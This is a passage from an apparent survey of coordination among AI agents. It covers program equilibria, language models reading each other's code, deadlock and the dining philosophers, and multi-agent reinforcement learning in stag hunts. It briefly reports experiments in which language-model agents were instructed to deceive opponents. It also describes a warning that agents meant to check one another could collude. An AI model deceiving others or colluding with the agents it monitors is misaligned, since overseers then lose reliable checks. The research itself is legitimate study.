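Unlike FairBot, the program can end up rewriting alone, which happens 5 per cent of the time against a partner that always patches. Compared with patching, it loses 0.15 on average against that partner and gains 7 against a copy of itself. If the partner must be one or the other, the program is worth using when the chance of a copy is more than 2 per cent (0.15 / 7.15). The threshold for rewriting unconditionally is 30 per cent.

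With three agents, the chain of simulations can fail to end. Suppose each run stops outright with probability ε = 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of the other agents. The number of simulations then tends to double at each level. Because both branches must end, the chance s that the whole tree ends satisfies s = ε + (1 − ε)s². It is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), or about 5 per cent.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, have each program determine its own "time step" and then control the random numbers in its simulations so that every program it simulates is at an earlier step. The steps eventually run out, so the chain of simulations must end. This method gives the widest range of equilibria only if the agents share a source of random numbers.

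### Programs that do not fit each other

That range is very wide. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments. Roughly, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could guarantee itself alone. In the interface example, an agent can guarantee itself 3 by patching, so joint rewriting, joint patching and any lottery between the two qualify, but a lone rewrite does not. The theorem doesn't establish which of these outcomes two separately written programs will reach, or whether they will reach any.

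*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) studies a simpler kind of commitment, a rule that gives a player's action for each action of the others. Suppose two people are deciding whether to go on holiday. The first will go exactly when the second goes, and the second will go exactly when the first stays home. No outcome fits both rules. If each will instead go exactly when the other does, two outcomes fit, since they can both go or both stay home.

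When several outcomes fit, Bastianello and Ismail choose one that is at least as good for everyone as the others. Two agents that each promise "I will rewrite exactly if you do" therefore both rewrite. When no outcome fits, or several do and none is best for everyone, they assume that every player gets the worst payoff. With four or more players, this assumption makes every combination of actions an equilibrium, because the rules can ensure that nobody who deviates alone reaches an agreement.

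Kalai and colleagues avoid this trouble by letting each agent's commitment depend on the other agents' commitments instead of on their actions. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that such commitments can refer to each other without end, and that the agents must reveal them. They train agents to offer simpler commitments.

Even agents that read each other's code perfectly can fail to coordinate, because they chose their programs beforehand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their users. The first user gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second user gets the reverse. Both get 1 from slot 3, and neither gets anything if the assistants choose different slots.

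Suppose each user expects the other's program to yield to one that always chooses the same slot. Both users then submit programs that always choose their own preferred slot, and both get 0. Each program can read the other's code, which shows that it won't yield, but neither contains an instruction for that case.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add one. Their renegotiation programs work as follows:

1. Check whether the partner's program can also renegotiate. If it can't, play the default program.
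2. Work out what would happen if both default programs played each other.
3. Look up a replacement for that outcome, which must be at least as good for both players.
4. If both programs name the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, play the default.

If both programs replace mismatched slots with slot 3, each user gets 1 instead of 0. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off whatever the default programs were and makes someone better off in at least one case. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that users lose nothing in expectation by being willing to renegotiate, provided they are certain that the other program won't punish that willingness.

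The programs must still name the same replacement. Under similar assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to accept the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, this guarantees each player 1, although a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give an average of 2. In the version of the interface example where the agent that goes first gets 6 and the follower gets 10, each is guaranteed 6. In the original version, the only efficient outcome is the joint rewrite, so each is guaranteed the full 10.

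These results assume that the programs can verify each other's structure. But some separately written programs can cooperate without a shared template. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that the proof-based FairBot cooperates with the version that simulates its opponent with probability 1 − ε.

### Can learned agents read each other?

The programs discussed so far state their rules explicitly, while a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles to giving one network another's weights as input. First, a network large enough to read its partner would be harder for the partner to read, so both would have to keep growing. Second, reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but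 not the behaviour, so two networks that act alike can have weights that look completely different.

Lin and colleagues have a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write each agent's strategy as ordinary code. The model reads the partner's current code and writes a program in response, then revises it using error messages and the payoffs from test games. The two agents take turns, and the procedure keeps the best pair of programs it has found.

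One test was the climbing game, which is similar to the stag hunt but harder. Both agents get 11 if they both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The third action is safer. If an agent expects its partner to choose either the first or the second action, it should choose the first only if it is at least 77 per cent sure that its partner will too. The agents immediately settled on the outcome that gives them 11 each, and they also found the best outcome in two other small games. In a grid world where two agents must collect food together, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages.

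Reading code may have contributed little to the agents' success in the climbing game. If both agents start with the second action, which gives each of them 7, each agent's best reply to its partner's code is to keep playing that action. Agents that reach 11 immediately probably just picked the best cell of the payoff table. The programs also don't read each other when they run, because each agent reads its partner's code earlier, while writing its own. This is more like moving second after seeing the first move than like FairBot.

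Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, separately tested how well language models read programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

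If half of all partners would join, and a reader with 88 per cent accuracy makes both kinds of error equally often, it will be right 88 per cent of the time when it predicts that a partner will join. That is far above the coding agents' threshold of 30 per cent, but just below the 91 per cent that Yolum and Singh's customer needed to pay first. Newer models probably read code better. However, none of these strategies had to read the reader's own code, so the test leaves out the circularity that makes program games difficult.

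Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of a game. Each program received its opponent's code, and between stages the agents could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped.

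The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first stage. The agents still adapted to each other. Another language model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents mostly settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves and don't need to read code. In a different game, one deceptive agent simulated its opponent, but avoided the endless regress by using a simple stand-in for the opponent's program.

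The researchers then used the average payoffs to model a population in which more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix, as in a stag hunt. Since the agents could also learn from repeated play, the experiment doesn't show how much of their cooperation came from reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which reinforcement-learning agents that were transparent to each other did not converge to cooperation.

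People have found reading programs difficult too. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), code analysis was so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament gave the programs a safe way to simulate each other instead. Oesterheld recalls that many entries in an early tournament looked for particular words in the opponent's program, and he thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

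Most deployed agents would know less about a partner than its full program. They might be able to query it without seeing its weights, or know only that it belongs to the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues represent this by giving each program a belief about which program its partner is running. The belief can range from identifying the program exactly to revealing nothing, which returns the players to the original game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that a population of competing programs settled on. They regard this as a warning because they are concerned with agents that are supposed to check one another, and cooperation between such agents would be collusion.

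## Circular waiting for shared resources

An agent that needs a file its partner holds gains little from being able to read the partner's program. In the held-resources version of the interface example, each agent has locked one of the two files and is waiting for the other file. Each may know that its partner also wants the rewrite, but neither releases its file until it has finished.

### Four conditions and a graph

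Coffman and colleagues identified four conditions that must all hold before agents can deadlock over resources:

- *Mutual exclusion.* Only one agent can use a resource at a time.
- *Hold and wait.* An agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- *No preemption.* Nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it.
- *Circular wait.* The agents form a circle in which each waits for something the next one holds.

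Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. Two coding agents could each edit their own copy of a file and merge the copies later, which removes mutual exclusion but risks the incompatible changes that *CooperBench* warns about. A supervisor could take a lock away from an agent after an hour, but the agent would lose its unfinished work. A reader's notes on *System Deadlocks* list two ways to remove hold and wait. An agent can request everything it needs at once, or it can release what it holds whenever it fails to get something more. A coding agent often can't request everything at once because it learns which files it needs only as it works. If agents release and retry instead, two of them can keep blocking each other by retrying at the same time, which turns the deadlock into a livelock.

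A wait graph has a point for each agent and an arrow from one agent to another if the first is waiting for something the second holds. The two coding agents have arrows pointing to each other, which form a loop. A program can find such loops by following the arrows from each agent and checking whether they lead back to an agent it has already passed. *No, you can't always get what you want*, a chapter of a University of Illinois coursebook, gives a short procedure for this.

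UC Davis' course handout *Four Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Deadlock* treats the four conditions as a guarantee of deadlock as well as a requirement for it. That is right if there is only one of each resource, but Coffman and colleagues also consider interchangeable resources, such as disk drives. With these, all four conditions can hold without deadlock. Suppose agents A and C each hold one of two identical test servers, and B holds a database. A is waiting for the database and B for either server, so A and B form a loop. But C is still working, and when it finishes, B can take C's server, complete its own work and free the database for A.

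### The dining philosophers

Computer scientists usually study circular waiting through a puzzle from Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up their left forks at once, each then waits for the fork held by the neighbour on the right.

A fixed order of picking up forks prevents this. Number the forks from 1 to 5, and have each philosopher pick up the lower-numbered of its two forks first. The proof supposes that a deadlock happens anyway:

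1. Each philosopher in the circle holds one fork and is waiting for another, which the next philosopher in the circle holds.
2. The fork it holds must be its lower-numbered one, because it picks that one up first. So it is waiting for a fork with a higher number than the one it holds.
3. The next philosopher holds that higher-numbered fork and is waiting for one with a higher number still.
4. The numbers therefore rise at every step around the circle, yet they must end at the number where they started. This is impossible, so there is no such circle.

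The proof works for any number of agents and resources, as long as every agent requests resources in ascending order. At the table, four philosophers pick up the fork on the same side first, and the one between forks 5 and 1 starts with the fork on the other side. The coding agents need only the rule "lock the sender's file before the receiver's". An agent that finds the sender's file locked then waits without holding a lock, so it doesn't block any other agent.

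A fixed order prevents deadlock but does not guarantee that every philosopher eats, because a slow one could still lose the race for its fork every time. *Prob methods in Concurrency* (2004), a set of lecture slides from École Polytechnique, distinguishes freedom from deadlock, which means that some philosopher eventually eats if any is hungry, from freedom from starvation, which means that every hungry philosopher eventually eats.

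### Why identical agents need chance

The fixed order works because the numbers make one philosopher act differently from the rest. In *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981), Lehmann and Rabin proved that without such a difference, no deterministic program can guarantee that the philosophers avoid deadlock. Their result covers symmetric, fully distributed systems, which École Polytechnique explains as those where the philosophers all run the same code from the same starting state, the forks all start alike, and there is no central control or memory. The program must also work whatever order the philosophers move in.

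To see why it fails, suppose the philosophers move in rounds. In each round, every philosopher can check, take or put down one fork.

1. All five start in the same state, so they all do the same thing in the first round. If one checks its left fork, they all check their left forks.
2. These are five different forks, so no philosopher's step affects what another finds in that round. They all get the same result and end the round in the same state.
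3. The same is true of every later round.
4. If one philosopher ever ate, all five would therefore be eating at the end of that round. Neighbours share a fork, so this can't happen, and nobody ever eats.

Lehmann and Rabin's randomised algorithm solves the problem by having each philosopher toss a coin to decide which fork to wait for first. Once the philosopher has that fork, it picks up the other and eats if the other is free. Otherwise, it puts the first fork down and tosses again. The philosophers still run the same program, but their coins eventually fall differently, and someone eats with probability 1.

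PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* gives a bound, proved by Lynch, Saias and Segala, on the time before some philosopher eats. It assumes that a philosopher trying to eat never waits more than one time unit for its next step. Whenever at least one philosopher is trying to eat, there is then at least a 1 in 8 chance that someone eats within 13 time units. After twenty such periods, or 260 time units, the chance that nobody has eaten is at most 7 per cent.

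*On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) showed that Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms can fail on other layouts, where more than two philosophers may share a fork. In the paper's alternative, philosophers give the forks random priorities, which in effect creates by chance the kind of order a designer could have set at the start.

### When it helps to think alike

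Identical agents have an advantage in a stag hunt. If two copies of one program face the same choice, each can conclude that the other will decide as it does. Then either both rewrite or both patch, and both do better by rewriting. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983.

It is controversial in the prisoner's dilemma because a player's choice does not cause its twin's. The dispute matters much less in a stag hunt, where rewriting is also the ordinary best reply to a twin that rewrites.

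This similarity is harmful when the agents need to act differently. Two identical coding agents that announced different formats would both keep switching. Five identical philosophers would all reach for the fork on the same side. Knowing that the others think alike doesn't help a deterministic agent, because the others make the same changes to their plans.

Hofstadter saw that superrational players would have to randomise in such cases. In his Platonia dilemma, twenty people can win a prize only if exactly one of them claims it. A rule that tells all twenty to claim, or all twenty not to, fails. If each claims with a probability of 1 in 20, there is about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one will. That is the highest chance they can get with a shared rule and independent draws.

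Copies of a language model usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can answer differently and are not identical in the strict sense of Lehmann and Rabin's theorem. But if a model reaches for its right fork 98 times in 100, five copies will all do so about 90 per cent of the time. A designer can also give each copy a number and a rule that uses it. The different inputs then make the copies act differently without any randomness.

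### Language models at the table

*DPBench* has copies of one model play the dining philosophers. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and whether its two forks are free. If two agents reach for the same fork at once, the lower-numbered agent gets it. An agent with both forks eats for one step, then puts them down and is hungry again.

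The default prompt explains the puzzle, warns of deadlock, and asks the agents to eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and the researchers ran 20 or 30 episodes for each condition. In the benchmark, deadlock means that every agent is hungry and holds exactly one fork. Because there are as many forks as agents, the agents must then all hold their left forks or all hold their right forks.

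The researchers compared simultaneous moves, where all the agents decide from the same view of the table, with sequential moves, where each agent sees the results of earlier moves. The second version of the benchmark covers five models and a player that moves at random.

| Five agents | Deadlock, simultaneous moves | Deadlock, taking turns | Episodes per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) | 20 |
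| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) | 30 |
| Random moves | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) | 30 |

(The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.)

With simultaneous moves, every model deadlocked more often than random play, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance. *DPBench* attributes this to "convergent reasoning", in which the agents independently arrive at the same plan. In one transcript, three GPT-5.2 agents each decide to follow a consistent order and take their right fork first, which leaves each of them with one fork. They seem to have misapplied the textbook remedy, which is to number the forks and have every philosopher take the lower-numbered one first. That makes one philosopher start on the opposite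 side from the others, which "right fork first" does not do.

Taking turns should help, because the last agent to move can see that one of its forks is already taken and can break the circle by waiting. It helped four of the five models. *DPBench* reports that the exception, Claude Opus 4.5, overused the wait action.

The benchmark counts a deadlock only when every agent is holding a fork, so waiting alone can't produce one. But an agent that takes one fork and then holds it while waiting to take the second gives the others time to take one each. This may be how Claude's caution led to deadlocks, although the rates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

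### What reduced the deadlocks

Most of the further tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five agents moving simultaneously unless the table says otherwise.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt gives the rules but no goals and no warning | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of earlier play (two lengths) | 85% and 90% | 0.15 and 0.27 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
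| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with an order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents | 10% | 1.11 |

The ordering prompt tells even-numbered agents to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. This prevents deadlock because the agents can't all end up holding the fork on the same side. It also produced the most meals at a table of five, exactly 22 in every episode, but the meals were divided unevenly. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly equal division, the groups scored 0.41, which is what a split of 10, 6, 6, 0 and 0 meals would score. Some neighbours reach first for the same fork, and the agent with the lower number always gets it, so starvation is a real possibility.

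The prompt to occasionally wait works even though it gives every agent the same instructions. This fits Lehmann and Rabin's result, since randomness in the model's answers can make some agents wait while others act. The prompt is slower, at about eight meals per episode. The prompt to predict the neighbours' actions also includes advice to wait if everyone is likely to grab at once, so it may work more because of that advice than because of any prediction.

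In *DPBench*, messages helped only when the agents exchanged several rounds of them. In the one-round condition, an agent sends its message with its move, so its neighbours read it too late. With three or five rounds, the agents discuss their plans before they move, so they can notice that they are all planning the same thing and agree on who will change. *DPBench* has no test with a single round before the move, so the improvement could come from the earlier timing or from the extra rounds.

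Late messages didn't clearly help any of the other models either. The deadlock rate rose from 25 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 77 to 93 per cent for Llama, while the rates for Claude and Grok changed little. GPT-5.2's agents did what their messages announced only 29 per cent of the time.

### How far the deadlock rates can be trusted

An episode ends as soon as every agent holds one fork, although any of them could release its fork at the next step. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents become blocked, but not whether they would have recovered. Even Lehmann and Rabin's randomised algorithm would sometimes be counted as deadlocked. If five philosophers toss their coins simultaneously, they all choose the same side 1 time in 16, and the benchmark would end the episode before they could put their forks down. The random players' deadlocks are probably temporary too. If they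 choose each of the four actions equally often, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of them releases its fork at the next step.

The comparison with taking turns is also uneven. In 30 steps, five agents get 30 moves each if they act simultaneously but only six if they take turns, because each agent's move then counts as a step. GPT-5.2's simultaneous deadlocks came after about 12 steps on average, or 12 moves per agent, which is twice as many as agents taking turns get. Its 0 per cent deadlock rate when taking turns might rise in longer episodes.

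Convergent reasoning also does not explain why larger groups deadlocked so much less often. Suppose deadlocks happen because each agent independently makes the same first grab with some high probability. A deadlock rate of 90 per cent with five agents then implies a probability of about 0.98 for each agent, which predicts a rate of 81 per cent with ten agents. The observed rate with ten was 10 per cent. Llama's rate also fell, from 77 per cent with five agents to 17 per cent with ten. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 95 per cent with three agents to 25 per cent with five, where the same calculation gives 92 per cent.

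Part of the explanation may be that a group gets several chances to deadlock in one episode. With five chances, and each agent independently making the same move as the others with a probability of 0.75 each time, groups of five deadlock in about 74 per cent of episodes and groups of ten in about 25 per cent. Those figures are at the edges of the confidence intervals for Gemini. But agents that make the same move only three times in four are hardly reasoning identically. The prompt also states the size of the group, so the agents may play differently in larger groups. *DPBench* shows that identical reasoning causes some deadlocks, as in the GPT-5.2 transcript, but not that it causes most of them.

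All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The prompt comparison used one model and 20 episodes per prompt, so even an observed rate of 0 per cent is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. Still, the model went from deadlocking in every episode to deadlocking in none when only its instructions changed, so for this model at least, deadlock depends heavily on how the designer sets up the task.

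### Finding the circle while the agents run

Designers can also let circular waits form and then break them. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of characters in video games. One language model plans for the whole team, writing a chain of actions for each agent in a single call. A chain can include waits for another agent to start or finish a certain step, or for an object to reach a certain state, such as a pot being full.

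A separate program carries out the chains and keeps a graph with an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. When one agent starts to wait for a second, the program checks whether the second is already waiting for the first, directly or through other agents. If it is, the new arrow would close a loop, so the program requests a new plan from the language model. The check takes little enough computation to run constantly because each agent normally waits for only one other, so the program has at most one arrow to follow from each.

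The graph leaves out waits for objects, so it misses some circular waits. Suppose one cook is waiting for the pot to be full, but only the second cook can fill it, and the second is waiting for the first to finish a step. Neither can proceed, but the graph shows only the second cook's wait. You et al. leave such cases to a time limit or to another part of the system that looks for outdated plans.

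You et al. tested the system on the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents make soup together. In a version with scripted accidents, such as a dropped plate, it completed 93 per cent of tasks on one kitchen layout, against 71.5 per cent for the best rival based on a language model. It is hard to tell how much the deadlock check contributed, because the main comparisons don't include a version without it, although the system was tested without the part that looks for outdated plans. The model was also trained with a heavy penalty for plans that deadlock, which made such plans rarer in the first place.

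The method relies on knowing who is waiting for whom. The philosophers in *DPBench* decide for themselves and never declare what they are waiting for, so a program would have to infer this from the forks they hold. When coding agents lock files, the program that grants the locks already has this information.

Once the program has found a circle, it must tell just one philosopher to release its fork. If it sent the same alarm to five identical philosophers, they might all put down their forks and then all pick them up again. SyncPlan's planner can also single out one agent because it writes a separate chain for each, but the method doesn't guarantee that the new plan will be free of circles.

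## Agents trained together by reinforcement learning

A designer who writes prompts or lock rules can set the order in which agents act. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies only a reward, and whether the agents learn to coordinate depends on which actions they happen to try at the same time.

In independent training, each agent learns from its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that if such agents settle on definite choices, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, but possibly a poor one. In joint training, a single learning process uses all the agents' observations and actions to learn the value of each combination of actions. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 combinations at every step, so joint training usually needs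 a shortcut.

### Why a shared reward is not enough

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies pairs of agents that always receive the same reward. One example is the climbing game, which Lin and colleagues' code-writing agents solved immediately. Those agents could read the payoffs, but agents that learn by trial must discover them.

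| | Column agent: first action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent: first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

(Both agents receive the number in the cell.)

Early in training, both agents choose more or less at random. With a random partner, the row agent's average reward is −6.3 for its first action, −5.7 for its second and 1.7 for its third. The column agent's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore shift towards the third action, although the best outcome in the table occurs when both choose the first.

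From there the agents improve their reward without reaching the maximum. While the column agent keeps to its third action, the row agent finds that its second action yields 6 instead of 5. The column agent then finds that switching to its second action yields 7 instead of 6. They stop there because an agent that tries the first action alone gets −30.

Later researchers named this effect relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average payoff over everything the partner does, so it prefers an action that works with many partner choices to one that works very well with only one. In the climbing game, the partner's second action pulls down the average for the agent's first action. If the partner chose only between its first and third actions, with equal probability, the agent's first action would average 5.5 and its third 2.5.

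Claus and Boutilier's penalty game adds a choice between two equally good outcomes. The agents each get 10 if both choose the first action or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other chooses the third, they each get a penalty. Every other combination gives 0. When the penalty is worse than −8, the second action has the highest average payoff against a partner who chooses at random. The agents then avoid both good outcomes because they might choose different ones and be penalized.

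Claus and Boutilier proposed more optimistic exploration. An agent that judged each action by its best result so far would choose the first action in the climbing game, because its highest reward is 11 and the next-best action's is 7. But if the rewards were noisy, the agent would keep choosing an action that had once produced a high reward by chance.

### Lazy agents

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag et al., 2017) describes a different failure, found in joint training. One agent learns something useful, and a second agent's early attempts get in its way and lower the team's reward. The second agent, which the paper calls a "lazy agent", therefore learns to do nothing.

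Suppose one coding agent already earns its team 10 points a day. A second agent would raise the total to 18 once skilled, but for now its edits introduce bugs and lower the total to 8. Training therefore discourages it from editing, even though it needs the practice to improve. Unlike an agent that holds back in the volunteer's dilemma, this lazy agent gets no private advantage from doing so, since it receives the same team reward as its partner and would gain from being useful.

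Sunehag and colleagues addressed the lazy-agent problem by representing the team's value as a sum of one value per agent. This gives each agent credit for its own contribution, but the sum can't represent an action that is good only in combination with another agent's. Fitting such a sum to the climbing game while both agents choose at random gives an estimate of −9.2 when both take their first action and 8.8 when both take their third. The true values are 11 and 5, so the method doesn't eliminate relative overgeneralisation.

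### The policy gradient in a stag hunt

A similar trap appears with only two actions when each agent has its own reward. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied stag hunts with a harsh penalty for joining alone. In their example, agents get 4 each if both join and 1 each if both stay safe. An agent that joins alone gets −10, and the other gets 3.

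Many training methods use a policy gradient. They estimate how an agent's expected reward would change if it took an action slightly more often, and then adjust its probabilities in the direction that raises the reward. Let x be the probability that the agent joins and p the probability that its partner does. The agent's expected reward is

4xp − 10x(1 − p) + 3(1 − x)p + (1 − x)(1 − p).

1. Joining pays 4p − 10(1 − p) on average.
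2. Staying safe pays 3p + (1 − p) on average.
3. The slope of the expected reward with respect to x is the difference between these, which is 12p − 11.

Training therefore makes the agent join more often only if p is above 11/12, which is the threshold belief p* for these payoffs. The agent's own probability x does not appear in the slope, so joining often does not by itself lead the agent to keep joining. If both agents join nine times in ten, the slope is −0.2 for each, and both learn to join less. As each agent joins less often, the other's slope becomes more negative.

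Tang and colleagues proved a limit on how often this kind of learning reaches the better equilibrium. Let ε be the gain from joining when the other agent joins, divided by the loss from joining alone. In this game, ε is 1/11. If each agent's starting probability of joining is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and ε is below 1, the chance that both end up joining is at most 1 − 1/(1 + ε)². This bound equals 1 − p*², the chance that at least one agent starts above the threshold p*.

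The actual chance can be much lower, because one agent above the threshold is often not enough. If both agents follow the exact gradient at the same speed, they end up joining only when their starting probabilities add up to more than 2p*.

| Payoff for joining alone | Threshold p* | Upper limit from the theorem | Chance with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.86 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 16% | 1.4% |
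| −20 | 0.95 | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| −50 | 0.98 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Tang and colleagues also trained agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method, on every version in the table except −10. In ten runs of each version, the agents rarely learned to join, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

In the interface example, where p* is 0.3, the same calculation gives an 82 per cent chance of a joint rewrite. However, the outcome depends a good deal on where the agents start. An untrained network usually gives its actions roughly equal probabilities, so both agents start near one half. From there, the gradient leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

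Agents can also learn to cooperate and then stop. Tang and colleagues trained two agents on a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells. Two players catch cells faster by surrounding them together, but the larger player can eat the smaller one. With ordinary training, the agents learned to hunt and occasionally worked together. Then one agent happened to eat the other and received a large bonus. Both became aggressive and eventually kept apart and hunted alone.

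### Weight on the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained prosocial agents, each of which maximises (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally. They proved that in a two-player stag hunt, raising either agent's α enlarges the set of starting points that lead both agents to hunt the stag.

With Tang and colleagues' example payoffs, a prosocial agent's threshold is (11 − 13α)/12, which falls from 0.92 for a selfish agent (α = 0) to 0.375 at equal weights (α = 0.5). Equal weights bring the threshold below one half in any such stag hunt. An agent with equal weights values a mismatch the same whichever agent joins, so if its partner is equally likely to join or not, it does better by joining, because both joining is better than neither joining. In the exact-gradient calculation, the chance that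 both agents join rises from 1.4 per cent when both are selfish to 25 per cent when one is prosocial and 72 per cent when both are.

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments, the reward was 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging, and varied for hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although the calculation suggests a larger difference. The selfish agent learned to hunt because its prosocial partner hunted so often. A developer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's reward, may therefore do better by making it prosocial.

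The results were weaker with five agents. On a star-shaped network, where one central agent plays with all the others, a prosocial agent in the centre could change the outcome. When everyone played with everyone, or when the lowest effort in the group determined the payoff, even many prosocial agents sometimes made no difference. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that an agent with α near 1 may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the pair.

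### Training on the wrong rewards

Tang and colleagues' remedy is to train agents on many altered versions of the game and then test them on the original. They prove that if the altered games' four payoffs are random, the probability that N attempts find the outcome in which both agents join is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, however harsh the original penalty.

This works because about three in eight of the random games end with both agents joining. In a quarter of the games, joining is better whatever the partner does, and in another quarter staying safe is. In another quarter, each agent does best to match its partner, and half of these games end with both joining. In the rest, each does best to do the opposite of its partner. Three in eight is slightly below the 40 per cent in the theorem, but ten attempts still succeed at least once about 99 per cent of the time. The agents then keep joining when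 the original payoffs return, because each starts with a partner that joins.

A larger test was Monster-Hunt, played on a grid of 25 squares. An agent gains 2 points for an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone, while agents that catch it together gain 5 each. Ordinary training, training with a shared reward, and several methods that encourage exploration all failed to find the best joint strategy. With some altered rewards, the agents learned to walk to one square together and wait for the monster. After further training on the original rewards, they learned to meet first and then chase it.

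In the version of Agar.io that does not penalise agents for losing mass, this method produced an average reward of 8.9, compared with 3.3 from training the same number of agents on unaltered rewards and keeping the best. In the version with a penalty, the advantage was much smaller, at 4.3 against 3.8. Tang and colleagues ran each experiment three times. The method also needs a designer who can retrain all the agents and knows which events in the game are worth rewarding differently.

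### Gifts

If nobody can change the agents' rewards from outside, the agents may be able to transfer some to each other. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021), each agent could give its partner 10 points along with its usual action. In a single round, an agent always does better by keeping the points, so no equilibrium includes gifts.

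The agents learned using deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action, and usually took the action with the highest estimate. Hunting together gave each agent a reward of 2, and foraging gave a reward of 1. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with all agents hunting.

| Game | Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, low risk | −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
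| Two agents, medium risk | −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Two agents, high risk | −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three agents | −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents | −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two agents, ten rounds | −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where the risk was greatest, but even then about four pairs in five still learned to forage. An agent receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift does not make hunting safer in a single round, although Wang and colleagues describe it as reducing the partner's risk. The benefit must come from how gifts affect learning. In the policy-gradient version they analysed, giving lowers an agent's average reward, so its actions without a gift look better by comparison. Training then gives the largest boost to whichever of those actions the agent already takes most often. An agent that mostly hunts can therefore keep hunting with a partner that is still below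 the threshold.

### Learning rules that select an equilibrium

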